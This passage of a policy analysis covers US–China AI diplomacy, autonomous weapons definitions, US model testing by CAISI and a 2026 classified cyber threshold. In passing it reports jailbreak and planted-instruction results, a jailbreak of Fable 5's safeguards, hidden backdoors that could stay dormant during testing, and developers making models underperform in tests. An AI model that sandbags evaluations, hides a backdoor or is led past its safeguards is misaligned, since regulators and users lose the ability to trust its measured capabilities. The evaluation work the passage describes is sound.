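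A common explanation is that the two governments sent mismatched delegations. Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, writes that the United States brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while China brought foreign policy experts who wanted export controls lifted. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), who like Singer were not delegates, make the same argument in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* and add that the meeting focused on military uses of AI, which neither government's readout mentions.

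The lists of delegates support only part of this explanation. China sent officials from four bodies that deal with technology, industry or the economy, including the Cyberspace Administration, which regulates Chinese chatbots. The American leaders were themselves foreign policy officials, from the NSC and the State Department. But leadership mattered more than attendance, and Geopolitechs observes that the Foreign Ministry department responsible for relations with America ran the Chinese side, rather than the agencies that usually negotiate on AI. It concludes that Beijing treated the dialogue largely as a way to steady the relationship, much as it had treated climate talks, whereas Washington wanted a specialised channel for managing risk.

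This explains why the Geneva talks achieved little, but not why the two sides never met again, because China publicly backed a second round three months later. Sullivan met Foreign Minister Wang Yi near Beijing on August 27–28, 2024. According to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Wang Yi and U.S. National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan Hold Strategic Communication* (2024), they agreed to hold a second round of AI talks "at an appropriate time". The White House's *Readout of National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan's Meeting* (2024) mentions only "next steps" on AI safety and risk, in a list with counternarcotics and military communications. China's account was therefore more definite about further talks, even though China supposedly considered the subject academic. The agreement committed China to little, however, since "an appropriate time" set no deadline.

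The American election, then ten weeks away, is probably a large part of the reason the talks did not continue. A week after Geneva, RSIS (2024), a research school in Singapore, had warned that a Trump administration might suspend them. Geopolitechs describes the new administration as lukewarm about an AI safety dialogue and more concerned with chip controls. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua CISS, writing in *Foreign Policy* in 2026, noted that the two countries had held no formal AI dialogue in the two years after Geneva. Center, who had co-led the American team, was still wary of the format. In September 2026, *How the last U.S.-China talks on AI could inform this week's summit* (Summers, Acovino and Jarenwattananon, 2026) introduced its interview with him as a discussion of his doubts about the coming Trump–Xi meeting.

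### The statement in Lima

Biden and Xi met for the last time as presidents at a summit of Pacific economies in Lima. The White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024) says they "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The English wording in *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden in Lima* (2024), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, is the same except that it uses "stressed" instead of "affirmed".

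The Chinese wording is slightly less clear. 韩 and 杨, reporting for Xinhua, give it as 应维持由人类控制核武器使用的决定. The natural reading matches the English, but it can also be read as "should maintain the decision that humans control the use of nuclear weapons", which would suggest the leaders were confirming an existing policy. China's official English version confirms the first reading. The sentence does not mention AI in either language, and only the surrounding passage connects it to AI. Xinhua's *Xi, Biden affirm need to enhance international AI cooperation* (2024) made the connection explicit by adding "instead of AI" after "human control".

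The readouts differed more in the sentences around the nuclear control statement. The White House reported that the leaders also affirmed the need to address the risks of AI systems and stressed prudence in developing military AI. China's main readout omits both points, but the Foreign Ministry's spokesperson included them later the same day in *An Overview of the Meeting Between Chinese and US Presidents in Lima* (2024). Comparing only the first two texts would therefore wrongly suggest a disagreement about AI risk.

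China had changed its position to reach this agreement. At the time of the Geneva talks, the analyst Paul Scharre pointed out that the United States had promised in 2022 to keep a human in the loop for nuclear weapons and that China's military had not. Keaten (2024) reported in *Top US and Chinese officials begin talks on AI in Geneva* that Scharre called strict human control "a low bar to clear". GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes* notes that China had reportedly resisted nuclear arms talks of any kind for months before Lima. In the White House's *On the Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024), a journalist asked Sullivan why Beijing had changed its position after declining to join a text on military AI at a conference in Seoul that autumn. Sullivan declined to speak for the Chinese but said the two sides had not had this agreement at Woodside and now did.

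Commentators disagree about whether to call the statement an "agreement". Sullivan used the word in Lima, and in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* (Sullivan, 2026) he called the statement the two leaders' first substantive joint statement on the national security risks of AI. MacCarthy and Schonander argue that it was not a formal agreement, because each government would have kept humans in control whatever the other did. In their view, the negotiators settled only the timing and setting of the announcement. They are right that it was not formal, since neither government signed anything. But the two governments' nearly identical wording shows that officials worked it out together, which gives the statement more weight than an ordinary readout.

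### What the nuclear role limit requires

The Lima statement limits AI's role, so it does not require anyone to measure what AI can do. A government could build the most capable AI in the world and still comply, as long as a person decides whether to use nuclear weapons.

Neither country gives up a lead by accepting such a rule. The Lima wording doesn't look like the kind of trap Sullivan described, because it gives neither side a reason to slow its research or ask for chips in return. It also required little of either government in practice. Sullivan told reporters that he saw no imminent risk of anyone giving AI control of nuclear weapons, and that he was more worried about the long-term danger of two nuclear powers with advanced AI being unable to agree on "basically anything" in those fields.

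The statement has no means of verification. Inspectors can count missiles, but to check this promise they would need to see how a rival's nuclear command system works, which is among either country's most closely guarded secrets. Even full access might not be enough, because a software change could remove human control after the inspectors left.

The leaders did not define "decision" or "control", so a government could claim that both of the following hypothetical arrangements comply. In the first, an AI system reports an incoming attack with 97% confidence and recommends a launch, and the president has six minutes to respond. The president makes the decision, but almost everything the president knows about the attack comes from the system. In the second, a leader in a crisis chooses to activate a system that will fire automatically if its sensors detect nuclear explosions and it loses contact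 with the capital. No person makes a decision at the moment of launch.

The earlier American commitment would deal better with the first case. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the Defense Department pledged to keep a human in the loop for all actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision to start or end the use of nuclear weapons. "Informing" includes the warning and the recommendation that precede the decision. Because the Lima wording covers only the decision itself, the joint position was narrower than the policy the United States had already adopted on its own.

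The statement gives little reason to expect that China would accept a capability threshold, because it has none of the features that Beijing objected to in American proposals. Sullivan reasonably defended it as a place to start, but he said he had received no assurances that Trump's team would carry it forward.

### Unacceptable autonomy in other weapons

The limit on AI's role agreed in Lima does not cover conventional weapons, and the statement on military decisions did not come until November 2026. Each government had already described how much autonomy it would accept in a weapon, China in papers for the UN's expert meetings on lethal autonomous weapons and the United States in a Defense Department directive.

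China's 2022 working paper divides autonomous weapons into acceptable and unacceptable ones. It lists five basic features of an unacceptable weapon, and is usually read to mean that a weapon must have all five to count as unacceptable. A hypothetical attack drone can illustrate this test. It circles a battlefield for up to 30 minutes, recognises tanks with its camera and dives into one without human approval. An operator can call it off by radio, and its software does not change after it leaves the factory.

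| Feature in China's definition | Does the drone have it? |
|---|---|
| Lethality: it carries enough explosive, or other means, to kill | Yes |
| Autonomy: no human intervenes or has control at any stage of the mission | Arguable, because the operator can intervene but doesn't have to |
| Impossibility of termination: nobody can stop it once it has started | No |
| Indiscriminate killing: it attacks whatever the conditions, situation or target | No, it looks for tanks |
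| Evolution: it learns by itself and develops beyond what people expected | No |

The drone selects whom to kill, yet it falls well outside the category. If the manufacturer removes the radio to prevent jamming, nobody can intervene or call the drone off any more, so it clearly has the first three features. It still isn't unacceptable, because it attacks only tanks and doesn't learn.

When a weapon must meet every condition in a definition, adding a condition can only remove weapons from the category. Five yes-or-no features allow 32 combinations, and only one has all five. A weapon with all five kills indiscriminately, can't be stopped and changes in ways its makers didn't foresee. Few commanders would want it near their own troops, so a ban would barely restrict an army.

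There is a reasonable case for requiring more than one feature. An ordinary artillery shell is lethal and nobody can recall it after firing, so a ban based on either feature alone would cover most of the world's artillery. A definition that combined lethality, autonomy and the impossibility of termination would exclude the shell, because the gunner chooses where it goes, but would include the drone without a radio. Also requiring indiscriminate killing and evolution would exclude that drone. At the UN Security Council in September 2025, Ma Zhaoxu spoke only of lethal weapons that operate without human intervention. That sounds much broader, but a sentence in a speech doesn't replace the definition in the working paper.

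The Chinese paper also leaves a gap between its two categories, acceptable and unacceptable weapons. Acceptable weapons may be highly autonomous, but they must comply with the laws of war, and humans must be able to suspend them at any time. The drone without a radio does not meet the suspension requirement, so it fits neither category.

The United States regulates how its military designs and approves such weapons. The Defense Department's Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023, defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. Both versions of the drone meet this definition. The directive doesn't ban them, but it requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Most such weapons must also pass a review by senior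 officials before development and another before they enter service.

The directive does not define "appropriate". American diplomats have told UN meetings that the term is deliberately flexible, because the right amount of judgement depends on the weapon and the situation. A commander could exercise that judgement by deciding where and when to launch the drone, without approving each target. This flexibility suits a missile defence system that has seconds to react, but outsiders have no fixed standard for judging whether the Pentagon has broken its own rule.

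The directive binds the American military, although military leaders can revise it or, in urgent cases, waive the reviews it requires. The Chinese paper is a negotiating position and contains no orders for China's armed forces.

Both governments consider it important to be able to stop a weapon. Under the directive, an autonomous weapon must finish its attack within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must break off the attack or get an operator's input before continuing. The drone without a radio can't contact an operator, but its designers could program it to disarm itself after 30 minutes. If it then passed testing and both reviews, the United States could deploy it, and China's list of unacceptable weapons would not cover it.

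## The 2025 US AI Action Plan and federal model testing

On July 23, 2025, six months after revoking the compute threshold, the Trump administration published *America's AI Action Plan*. The plan names the dangers for which the government should test frontier models and assigns the testing to CAISI, the Commerce Department's test centre. It sets no test result that would count as too dangerous and no consequence for a model that reaches one. CAISI has since published at least five evaluations of Chinese models, and in each it found them behind the best American ones.

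### The dangers in the plan

In the plan's introduction, reproduced by the Washington think tank CNAS (2025), the White House promises to prevent the misuse and theft of advanced technology and to monitor "emerging and unforeseen risks". The section on testing frontier models is more specific. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI welcomed its warning that the most powerful systems may soon pose new national security risks, including cyberattacks and help with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons. This list omits models that evade human control, which Biden's order covered along with most of the same dangers.

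According to Cybersecurity Dive, CAISI would evaluate these risks with frontier model developers, while NIST and other agencies would recruit more researchers. The White House also wanted agencies to monitor foreign frontier AI projects that matter for national security, a recommendation that researchers at the think tank IAPS specifically praised.

The plan also calls for investment in AI control, robustness and interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model). This research could eventually make capability thresholds more reliable, because testers currently have to judge a model mainly by its behaviour.

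The biosecurity section relies partly on a safeguard outside the AI model. Companies that make DNA and RNA to order can check the sequence and the customer before shipping. The White House wanted institutions with federal research funding to use only suppliers that carry out these checks. Screening can stop a dangerous order even if no one has tested the model the customer consulted.

Screening is weaker against organisms nobody has seen before. The Center for Health Security's *Biosecurity Guide to the AI Action Plan* distinguishes two dangers: language models increase the number of people who could make a known pathogen, while some specialised biological models could help design a new one that existing medicines and surveillance can't handle. A biological threshold would need at least two tests, because an uplift test on novices doesn't measure the second danger, where the likely user is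 already an expert.

The White House set no threshold for either. If CAISI had found in 2025 that a model gave novices substantial help with a nerve agent, it would have had no published level to compare the result with, and the plan gave it no power to delay the model's release. *White House releases “America’s AI Action Plan”* (2025), by the law firm McDermott Will & Schulte, describes the plan's goals as nonbinding. The entry *2025 AI Action Plan* in AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, classifies the plan as applying mainly to the government.

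The plan attaches a commercial consequence to one property of a model, its political bias. According to Global Government Forum's *US federal government launches action plan to ‘win AI race’*, the plan calls for the government to buy only from developers of frontier language models who ensure that their systems are objective and free from "top-down ideological bias".

Leaving out a threshold was defensible, because officials need testers and reliable tests before they can choose a sensible level. The administration set one 11 months later through a classified process, but the plan contained no deadline for choosing one, so a reader in 2025 could not have known that it would follow.

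### Exports, allies and Chinese influence

The plan's international chapter treats AI as a contest with China. The White House wanted to export American AI to allies, enforce controls on advanced chips more strictly, close gaps in controls on chipmaking equipment, and get other countries to adopt matching restrictions. The exports would include hardware, models, software and standards, according to Global Government Forum.

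In another section of the chapter, "Counter Chinese Influence in International Governance Bodies", the White House complained that Chinese companies had tried to shape international standards for facial recognition and surveillance. It also objected to burdensome regulations and vague codes of conduct, and did not propose negotiating limits on AI with China.

The United States would probably resist a shared threshold drafted in a UN body, where it expects Chinese influence. It could more easily agree on tests with allies and then invite China to use them, but China has opposed "exclusive groups" since its 2023 Initiative and would have had no part in drafting them. A direct agreement between the two governments would avoid both objections, and nothing in the plan forbids one.

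Chip controls would complicate such an agreement because they would strengthen Beijing's suspicion that American proposals to limit AI are a trap. A government could support both chip controls and limits on dangerous models without contradiction, since it may want to keep its lead and also avoid a disaster, but China would have little reason to trust that the US wanted both.

The White House also encouraged open-weight models. Testers would need to check these models against any threshold before release, because a company cannot recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded. With a closed model, the company could still withdraw access if the model turned out to be dangerous.

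### CAISI's mandate and agreements

CAISI replaced the US AI Safety Institute, which the Biden administration had set up inside NIST. When the Commerce Department announced the change, MeriTalk noted that the new name dropped the word "safety".

Much of the work continued, but its purpose shifted. In a 2024 national security memorandum, quoted in Wccftech's *Biden Admin Releases Sweeping Set Of Actions To Protect AI Misuse*, Biden told the old institute to test whether models could aid cyberattacks, speed up work on biological or chemical weapons, carry out malicious acts on their own, or automate the development of other models with such abilities. NIST now tells CAISI to focus on "demonstrable risks". That doesn't rule out tests of autonomy, but NIST no longer asks for them.

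CAISI also has tasks related to international competition. It measures how widely people use foreign AI, looks for backdoors and foreign influence in rivals' systems, and assesses which country is ahead in AI. It also works with NIST staff to ensure American "dominance" of international standards.

CAISI's predecessor signed the first voluntary testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024, and CAISI later renegotiated them to match the new administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. The agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed on May 5, 2026.

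These agreements let CAISI test a model before its public release and study it again afterwards. Developers often supply versions with reduced or no safeguards so that testers can see what the model can do when it doesn't refuse. The agreements also allow classified testing and the participation of experts from other agencies. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some of them on still unreleased models. NIST says the results inform the government and help companies make voluntary improvements, but it mentions no score at which a company would have to hold a model back.

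### The evaluations of Chinese models

CAISI can test most leading Chinese models without an agreement because it can download their weights. The table gives one cyber result from each evaluation. The benchmarks changed as models improved, so only scores on the same benchmark are comparable.

| Published | Chinese model | American comparison models | Share of cyber benchmark solved |
|---|---|---|---|
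| September 2025 | DeepSeek V3.1, R1-0528 and R1 | GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss, Opus 4 | CVE-Bench: V3.1 37%, Opus 4 67% |
| December 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking | GPT-5, Opus 4, gpt-oss | CVE-Bench: K2 51%, Opus 4 67% |
| May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 mini, Opus 4.6 | CTF-Archive-Diamond: V4 32%, GPT-5.5 71% |
| July 17, 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 | ExploitBench: GLM 21%, Mythos Preview 57% |
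| July 23, 2026 | Kimi K3 | Leading American models, unnamed | ExploitBench: K3 32%, American average 76% |

The first evaluation covered 19 benchmarks and was the most hostile in tone. In NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick called it a comparison of "American vs. adversary AI". CAISI found that agents running on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely as American ones to follow malicious instructions planted by an attacker. When given a common jailbreak (a prompt designed to get around a model's refusals), the same model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. CAISI also found that DeepSeek's models repeated misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives four times as often as the American models did.

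In December, CAISI called Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking the most capable Chinese model at the time of its release, but only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1. However, Kimi K2 Thinking scored 93% on a set of advanced school mathematics problems, compared with 92% for GPT-5.

For DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI (2026) estimated a lag of about eight months behind the American frontier. It used item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates students' abilities and the difficulty of exam questions at the same time. In CAISI's version, the probability that a model solves a task is

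p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

where θ is the model's ability and δ is the task's difficulty. If the two are equal, the model has a 50% chance. CAISI then puts abilities on a scale where 400 points mean a tenfold difference in the odds of success. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. The gap of 460 points means that GPT-5.5's odds are 10^(460/400), or about 14 times, as high. On a task that GPT-5.5 solves half the time, DeepSeek V4 Pro would succeed about 7% of the time.

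CAISI calculates the lag in months by finding when American models reached a similar score. That figure also depends on how fast American companies progress, so it can't serve as a threshold. The underlying ability score could serve as one if both governments fixed the benchmarks and their weights.

DeepSeek put the gap at three to six months, according to CFR's *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*. CAISI attributed part of the difference to benchmark choice, since the model did worse on some benchmarks that DeepSeek's report left out. CAISI also found that DeepSeek V4 Pro cost less to run than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks.

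CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) is more favourable. It judges GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, to have probably been the most capable open-weight model at that time. It rates the model's overall ability as on par with GPT-5.2 from December 2025, and its cyber ability as on par with Opus 4.6 from February 2026. In testing, publicly known hijacking attacks never worked on GLM-5.2. The model refused most openly malicious cyber requests, but in ten tasks where testers asked for working exploits without stating a malicious purpose, it never refused.

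CAISI ran the Kimi K3 test jointly with its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute (UK AISI). In *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), they gave the model 41 known flaws in the software that runs web code in the Chrome browser. Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, running code of its own choosing on the target, whereas the leading American models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

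The testers also had Kimi K3 attack a simulated company network of about 20 machines, a 32-step task that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. It reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models, and completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended networks on its own once it had initial access. The simulation had no active defenders, so the result is weaker evidence about well-protected companies. Still, the conclusion describes what a model can do regardless of how its rivals perform, as a threshold would have to.

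### The Chinese response

The Chinese government does not appear to have replied publicly to any of these evaluations. Chinese state media have estimated a much smaller gap. According to China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), the best Chinese models were about 3% behind their American rivals in performance in October 2026.

A gap of 3% and a lag of eight months could both be accurate. In CAISI's own results, DeepSeek V4 Pro matched GPT-5.5 on one mathematics benchmark but scored 39 percentage points lower on the cyber benchmark. How large the average gap looks therefore depends on which tests are included.

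*China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) reported in July that Chinese authorities had also started building a safety benchmark for AI models, to address concerns such as data leaks and false answers. In October, Moonshot, a leading Chinese developer, released an upgraded Kimi and deliberately limited its ability to carry out cyberattacks, according to China Daily's *Moonshot AI launches upgraded Kimi model* (2026). The company may have been reacting to the July test or to Chinese regulators, or it may have decided on its own.

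### Whether CAISI could supply a neutral measure

CAISI's methods are better suited to a shared threshold than its mandate suggests. It committed to a set of benchmarks before testing DeepSeek V4 Pro, so it could not pick the ones on which the model did badly. It reproduced some of the developers' results to check that it was running their models properly. For mathematics, it used Z.ai's recommended prompt; GLM-5.2 scored 5–10% lower without it. It also published results favorable to Chinese companies on cost and open-weight performance. Many of the benchmarks are public, so Chinese testers can run them on the same downloaded weights.

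China would nevertheless have good grounds for refusing CAISI as a judge. CAISI promotes American dominance, so it has an interest in the outcome, and its count of Communist Party narratives measures political content that has little to do with dangerous capability. Some of the benchmarks are private, which keeps developers from training on the answers but also prevents Beijing from checking the questions. Chinese officials also cannot verify the American scores in Kimi K3's test, because the American models were unnamed (Shen, 2026, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*).

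In the safeguard comparisons, CAISI tested GLM-5.2 on its own servers, without any filters that Z.ai might add to its online service, but tested the American models with their companies' filters switched on. This is a fair way to judge open weights, which anyone can run unfiltered, but it makes the comparison with the American models uneven. CAISI acknowledged that Z.ai's service might give different results.

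American politics could also affect what CAISI publishes. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story from November, reports that CAISI had no permanent leader, had stopped publishing its research and had begun reporting informally to a White House office. Critics feared that officials might alter or mute its findings. Its budget was $10 million a year, about one-eighth that of its British counterpart.

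American officials might not accept a good result for a Chinese model either. In a November report, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) warned that Chinese models can differ in behaviour and security in ways that ordinary evaluations may miss. A hidden backdoor, for example, could stay inactive throughout a test. Chinese officials could raise the same doubt about American models, and they would have less opportunity to investigate because the strongest American models are closed.

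A shared threshold would also reverse the incentives behind these comparisons. An American model's high cyber score reflects well on the United States in CAISI's rankings, but under a shared threshold it could require the company to delay a release. If the two governments had set a threshold at 40% on ExploitBench in July 2026, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 would have exceeded it, while GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 would have stayed below it. China might well accept CAISI's scores for that purpose. The United States would then have a reason to dispute them, and American developers would have a reason to make their models underperform in tests.

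Even if testers are honest, small differences in method could change whether a model near the threshold crosses it. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% on ExploitBench in CAISI's own report and 24% in its joint report with Britain, published six days later. It would have crossed a 23% threshold in the second report but not the first. Before trusting each other's scores, the US and Chinese governments could check for such differences by having CAISI and a Chinese laboratory run the same test on the same open-weight model. Neither would have to hand over a secret model, and a large difference between the scores would show that the methods needed work.

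## The US classified test for frontier models since June 2026

The federal government's first capability threshold for AI is in Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on June 2, 2026. Under the order, a classified test of cyber capabilities determines which models count as "covered frontier models", and their developers may choose to give the government early access. Before agencies finished designing this system, the administration used export controls to force two Anthropic models off the market and asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6.

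### The procedure in the order

The White House gave the Treasury, the NSA and the cybersecurity agency CISA 60 days to set up the procedure, in consultation with White House advisers and the Commerce Department. It has five steps:

1. The agencies develop a classified benchmarking process to assess the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models.
2. The NSA director determines the threshold for a covered frontier model, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and others.
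3. A developer may ask the government whether a model still under development meets the designation.
4. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before the planned release to "other trusted partners".
5. The developer and the government choose those partners together. The partners get the model early, partly so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

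The NSA director probably decides both where the threshold lies and which models exceed it. The order is slightly unclear on the second point, but it names no other official to designate models.

The 30 days end when the trusted partners receive the model, which may be before the public does. If a developer planned to give a model to its partners on September 1 and to everyone else on October 1, the government could have access from August 2, about two months before the public. Matt O'Brien of the Associated Press described the period as up to a month before public release, which would be right only if the partners and the public got the model on the same day.

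The order sets no consequence for a bad result. A developer could learn that its model is above the threshold, give the government 30 days of early access, and release the model on schedule regardless of what officials found. It could also decline to take part, although Breaking Defense (2026) pointed out that developers can't opt out of the NSA's benchmarking. The NSA could test any model already on sale, but by then it would be too late for early access to be useful.

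Designation can also widen access to a model. In the same order, Trump told the Department of Homeland Security to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities obtain cybersecurity tools, including covered frontier models "where appropriate". A model that is very good at finding software flaws can help defenders fix them, so models that meet the threshold can be useful as well as dangerous.

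The order's best-known clause bars anyone from reading the section on frontier models as authorizing a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". The clause covers only that section, and the order's general provisions preserve every agency's existing legal powers. The Commerce Department used one of those powers ten days after the order.

### Mythos and the 90-day draft

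In April 2026, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with an exceptional ability to find and exploit software flaws. Gizmodo reported that the company withheld a full public release and gave the model to a limited group of organisations to look for vulnerabilities. Until then, the Trump administration had treated AI safety testing as a burden. Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026) reported that by early May the National Cyber Director's office had held two meetings with industry about Mythos and similar models. The office was also discussing a plan for the Pentagon to lead safety tests of models used by federal, state and local governments.

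In late May, the White House was nearly ready to sign an executive order on AI and had invited leading AI executives to the ceremony, but Trump postponed it because he worried that the policy could weaken America's technological lead, according to *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026). Politico published the draft on May 22, and *White House Releases Executive Order on AI* (Pompilio, 2026) reports that the signed text was nearly identical.

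The lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) identifies two notable changes from the draft order. The signed order allows the government up to 30 days of access, down from 90 in the draft, though some in the industry wanted 14. The White House also added the commerce secretary to the officials the agencies must consult.

The shorter period matters because developers release new models quickly. Anthropic released Mythos 5 on June 9, about two months after announcing the first Mythos. Under the draft, a full review of the first model could still have been running when its successor was ready. But 30 days gives testers little time to find abilities that appear only when someone connects a model to better tools.

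### The export controls on Anthropic's models

Anthropic released two versions of the same model on June 9. Fable 5, for general use, had strong safeguards. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity. Three days later, the company received a Commerce Department directive to cut off both models for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled the models for everyone.

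The letter didn't explain the security concern. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traced it to a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Their prompts led the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic then gave the same tasks to weaker models. Several found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot, could write the same exploit code.

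If Anthropic's results are right, the directive denied foreigners an ability that a Chinese company already offered. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this conclusion, but its claim is specific enough for others to test. The government may also have feared more than what the one demonstration showed, since a method that gets past safeguards once might, with more work, give access to the stronger abilities that Fable 5 shares with Mythos 5.

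Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that blocks dangerous requests. It stopped the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, but it also blocked harmless coding requests more often. On June 26 the government let the company restore Mythos 5 to a group of American organisations, more than 100 of them according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day, 19 days after the directive. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the government had worked with the company to ensure the model's "alignment" with American interests.

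None of this relied on the new threshold, which the agencies were still designing. The dispute also concerned something the order doesn't measure. The NSA's test addresses what a model can do, while the Commerce Department was worried about whether Fable 5's safeguards would keep users from reaching those abilities. A government that cares about both needs a standard for each, and Anthropic acknowledged that no agreed standard for safeguards existed. It proposed scoring each jailbreak, or method of bypassing safeguards, on four criteria:

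- how far the method takes a user beyond what existing tools can do;
- how many different offensive tasks it works for;
- how little effort it takes to turn the result into an attack;
- how easily other people could find the method.

The Amazon technique would score low on the first criterion if weaker models can do the same things. But because that criterion compares a model with its rivals, the same jailbreak would score lower as other companies release stronger models, even if it does just as much harm.

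The directive's legal basis was also weak, according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*. The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, a confidential notice that one company now needs a licence for a particular export. The department cited a rule about military intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia, yet the directive covered nearly all foreigners. The essay also questions whether answering a foreigner's prompt exports anything, because the user never receives the model's weights or source code. The department could argue that users can copy a model's abilities through distillation, which involves collecting its answers on a huge scale. But it has previously said that potential access alone to a technology is not a release of it.

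### The limited release of GPT-5.6

Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported on June 25 that officials also wanted OpenAI to restrict the launch of GPT-5.6, and that Lutnick had discussed it with the company's chief executive, Sam Altman. The next day, OpenAI released the model only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. The company wrote that such a process should not become the long-term default, because it keeps the best tools from users and defenders.

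CAISI then ran more tests while OpenAI's technical experts were in Washington to answer questions. According to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026), the administration told OpenAI on July 7 that it could proceed, and the company announced a public launch for July 9. The restricted period lasted 13 days. The government used no legal order this time, but OpenAI had just seen what happened to Anthropic, which would have made the request harder to refuse.

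This release resembled the order's procedure more closely than the action against Anthropic did. OpenAI showed the government its model early, trusted partners received it first, and testers examined it. But the agencies had not finished the voluntary framework, and neither OpenAI nor the government announced that the NSA had placed GPT-5.6 above a threshold.

### The unpublished framework

On August 3 the White House announced that it had completed the framework by its deadline, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The White House discussed the contents with companies the next day but planned to show the details only to participants. Fortune (2026) reported that the companies at the White House meeting had agreed to the arrangement, but that the public and much of the industry still did not know what the thresholds were, which models were covered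 or who the trusted partners were.

In Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026), people briefed on the meetings said that a covered frontier model under the framework must be closed-source, have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks. They added that the framework doesn't clearly define "state-of-the-art". If their account is accurate, the framework is narrower than the order, which applies the cyber test to both open and closed models.

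Both limits weaken the threshold. "State-of-the-art" is relative, like the Bletchley definition of frontier models, so a dangerous model could stop qualifying when a better one appears. The exclusion of open models is more serious, because testing before release matters most for weights that a developer can't recall. The administration may have decided that giving trusted partners early access makes little sense when everyone will soon have the model. It also wants American open models to compete with Chinese ones, but neither reason makes a dangerous open model safer.

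More than two dozen groups from the left and the right asked the White House to publish the framework, according to Gold (2026), in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*. One nonprofit, Protect Democracy, sued under the Freedom of Information Act. The government agreed in September to look for certain records, but on October 30 it withheld everything it had found. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) describes the government's list of 30 documents, which total 60 pages:

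- a seven-page framework dated July 31;
- a seven-page draft of the executive order from May 24, which includes discussion of its legal authority;
- 28 messages to AI laboratories, 46 pages in all, that name trusted partners cleared for early access to a covered model.

The messages run from June 25 to September 17, so officials were approving partners more than a month before they finished the framework. The first message is dated the same day as the report that the government had asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6. In its letter, the government argued that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security" and that some records contained confidential business information. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported the refusal in early November. The White House had still not published the framework in early December.

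### The 2026 test and the 2023 compute line

The two American thresholds differ in all four parts.

| Part | Biden's order of 2023 | Trump's order of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Measure | Operations used in training | Cyber capabilities in a classified test |
| Line | 10^26, with lower figures for biological models | Secret |
| Who decides | The developer counts, and the Commerce Department can check | The NSA director, after consulting other officials |
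| Consequence | A mandatory report to the government | Voluntary access for up to 30 days |

The 2026 measure is much closer to the harm than training compute is. An American company could train a closed model with 5 × 10^24 operations and teach it to break into bank networks by having it practise on copies of them. Biden's order would not have covered this model, because its training compute is one-twentieth of the order's threshold, but a good cyber test would catch it.

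Suppose another company trains a model with 2 × 10^26 operations that is mediocre at hacking but gives novices expert help with a biological weapon. The 2023 order would have required the company to report the model and the results of any biological tests it had run. The same model could fall below the 2026 test's threshold, since the 2026 order mentions only cyber capabilities.

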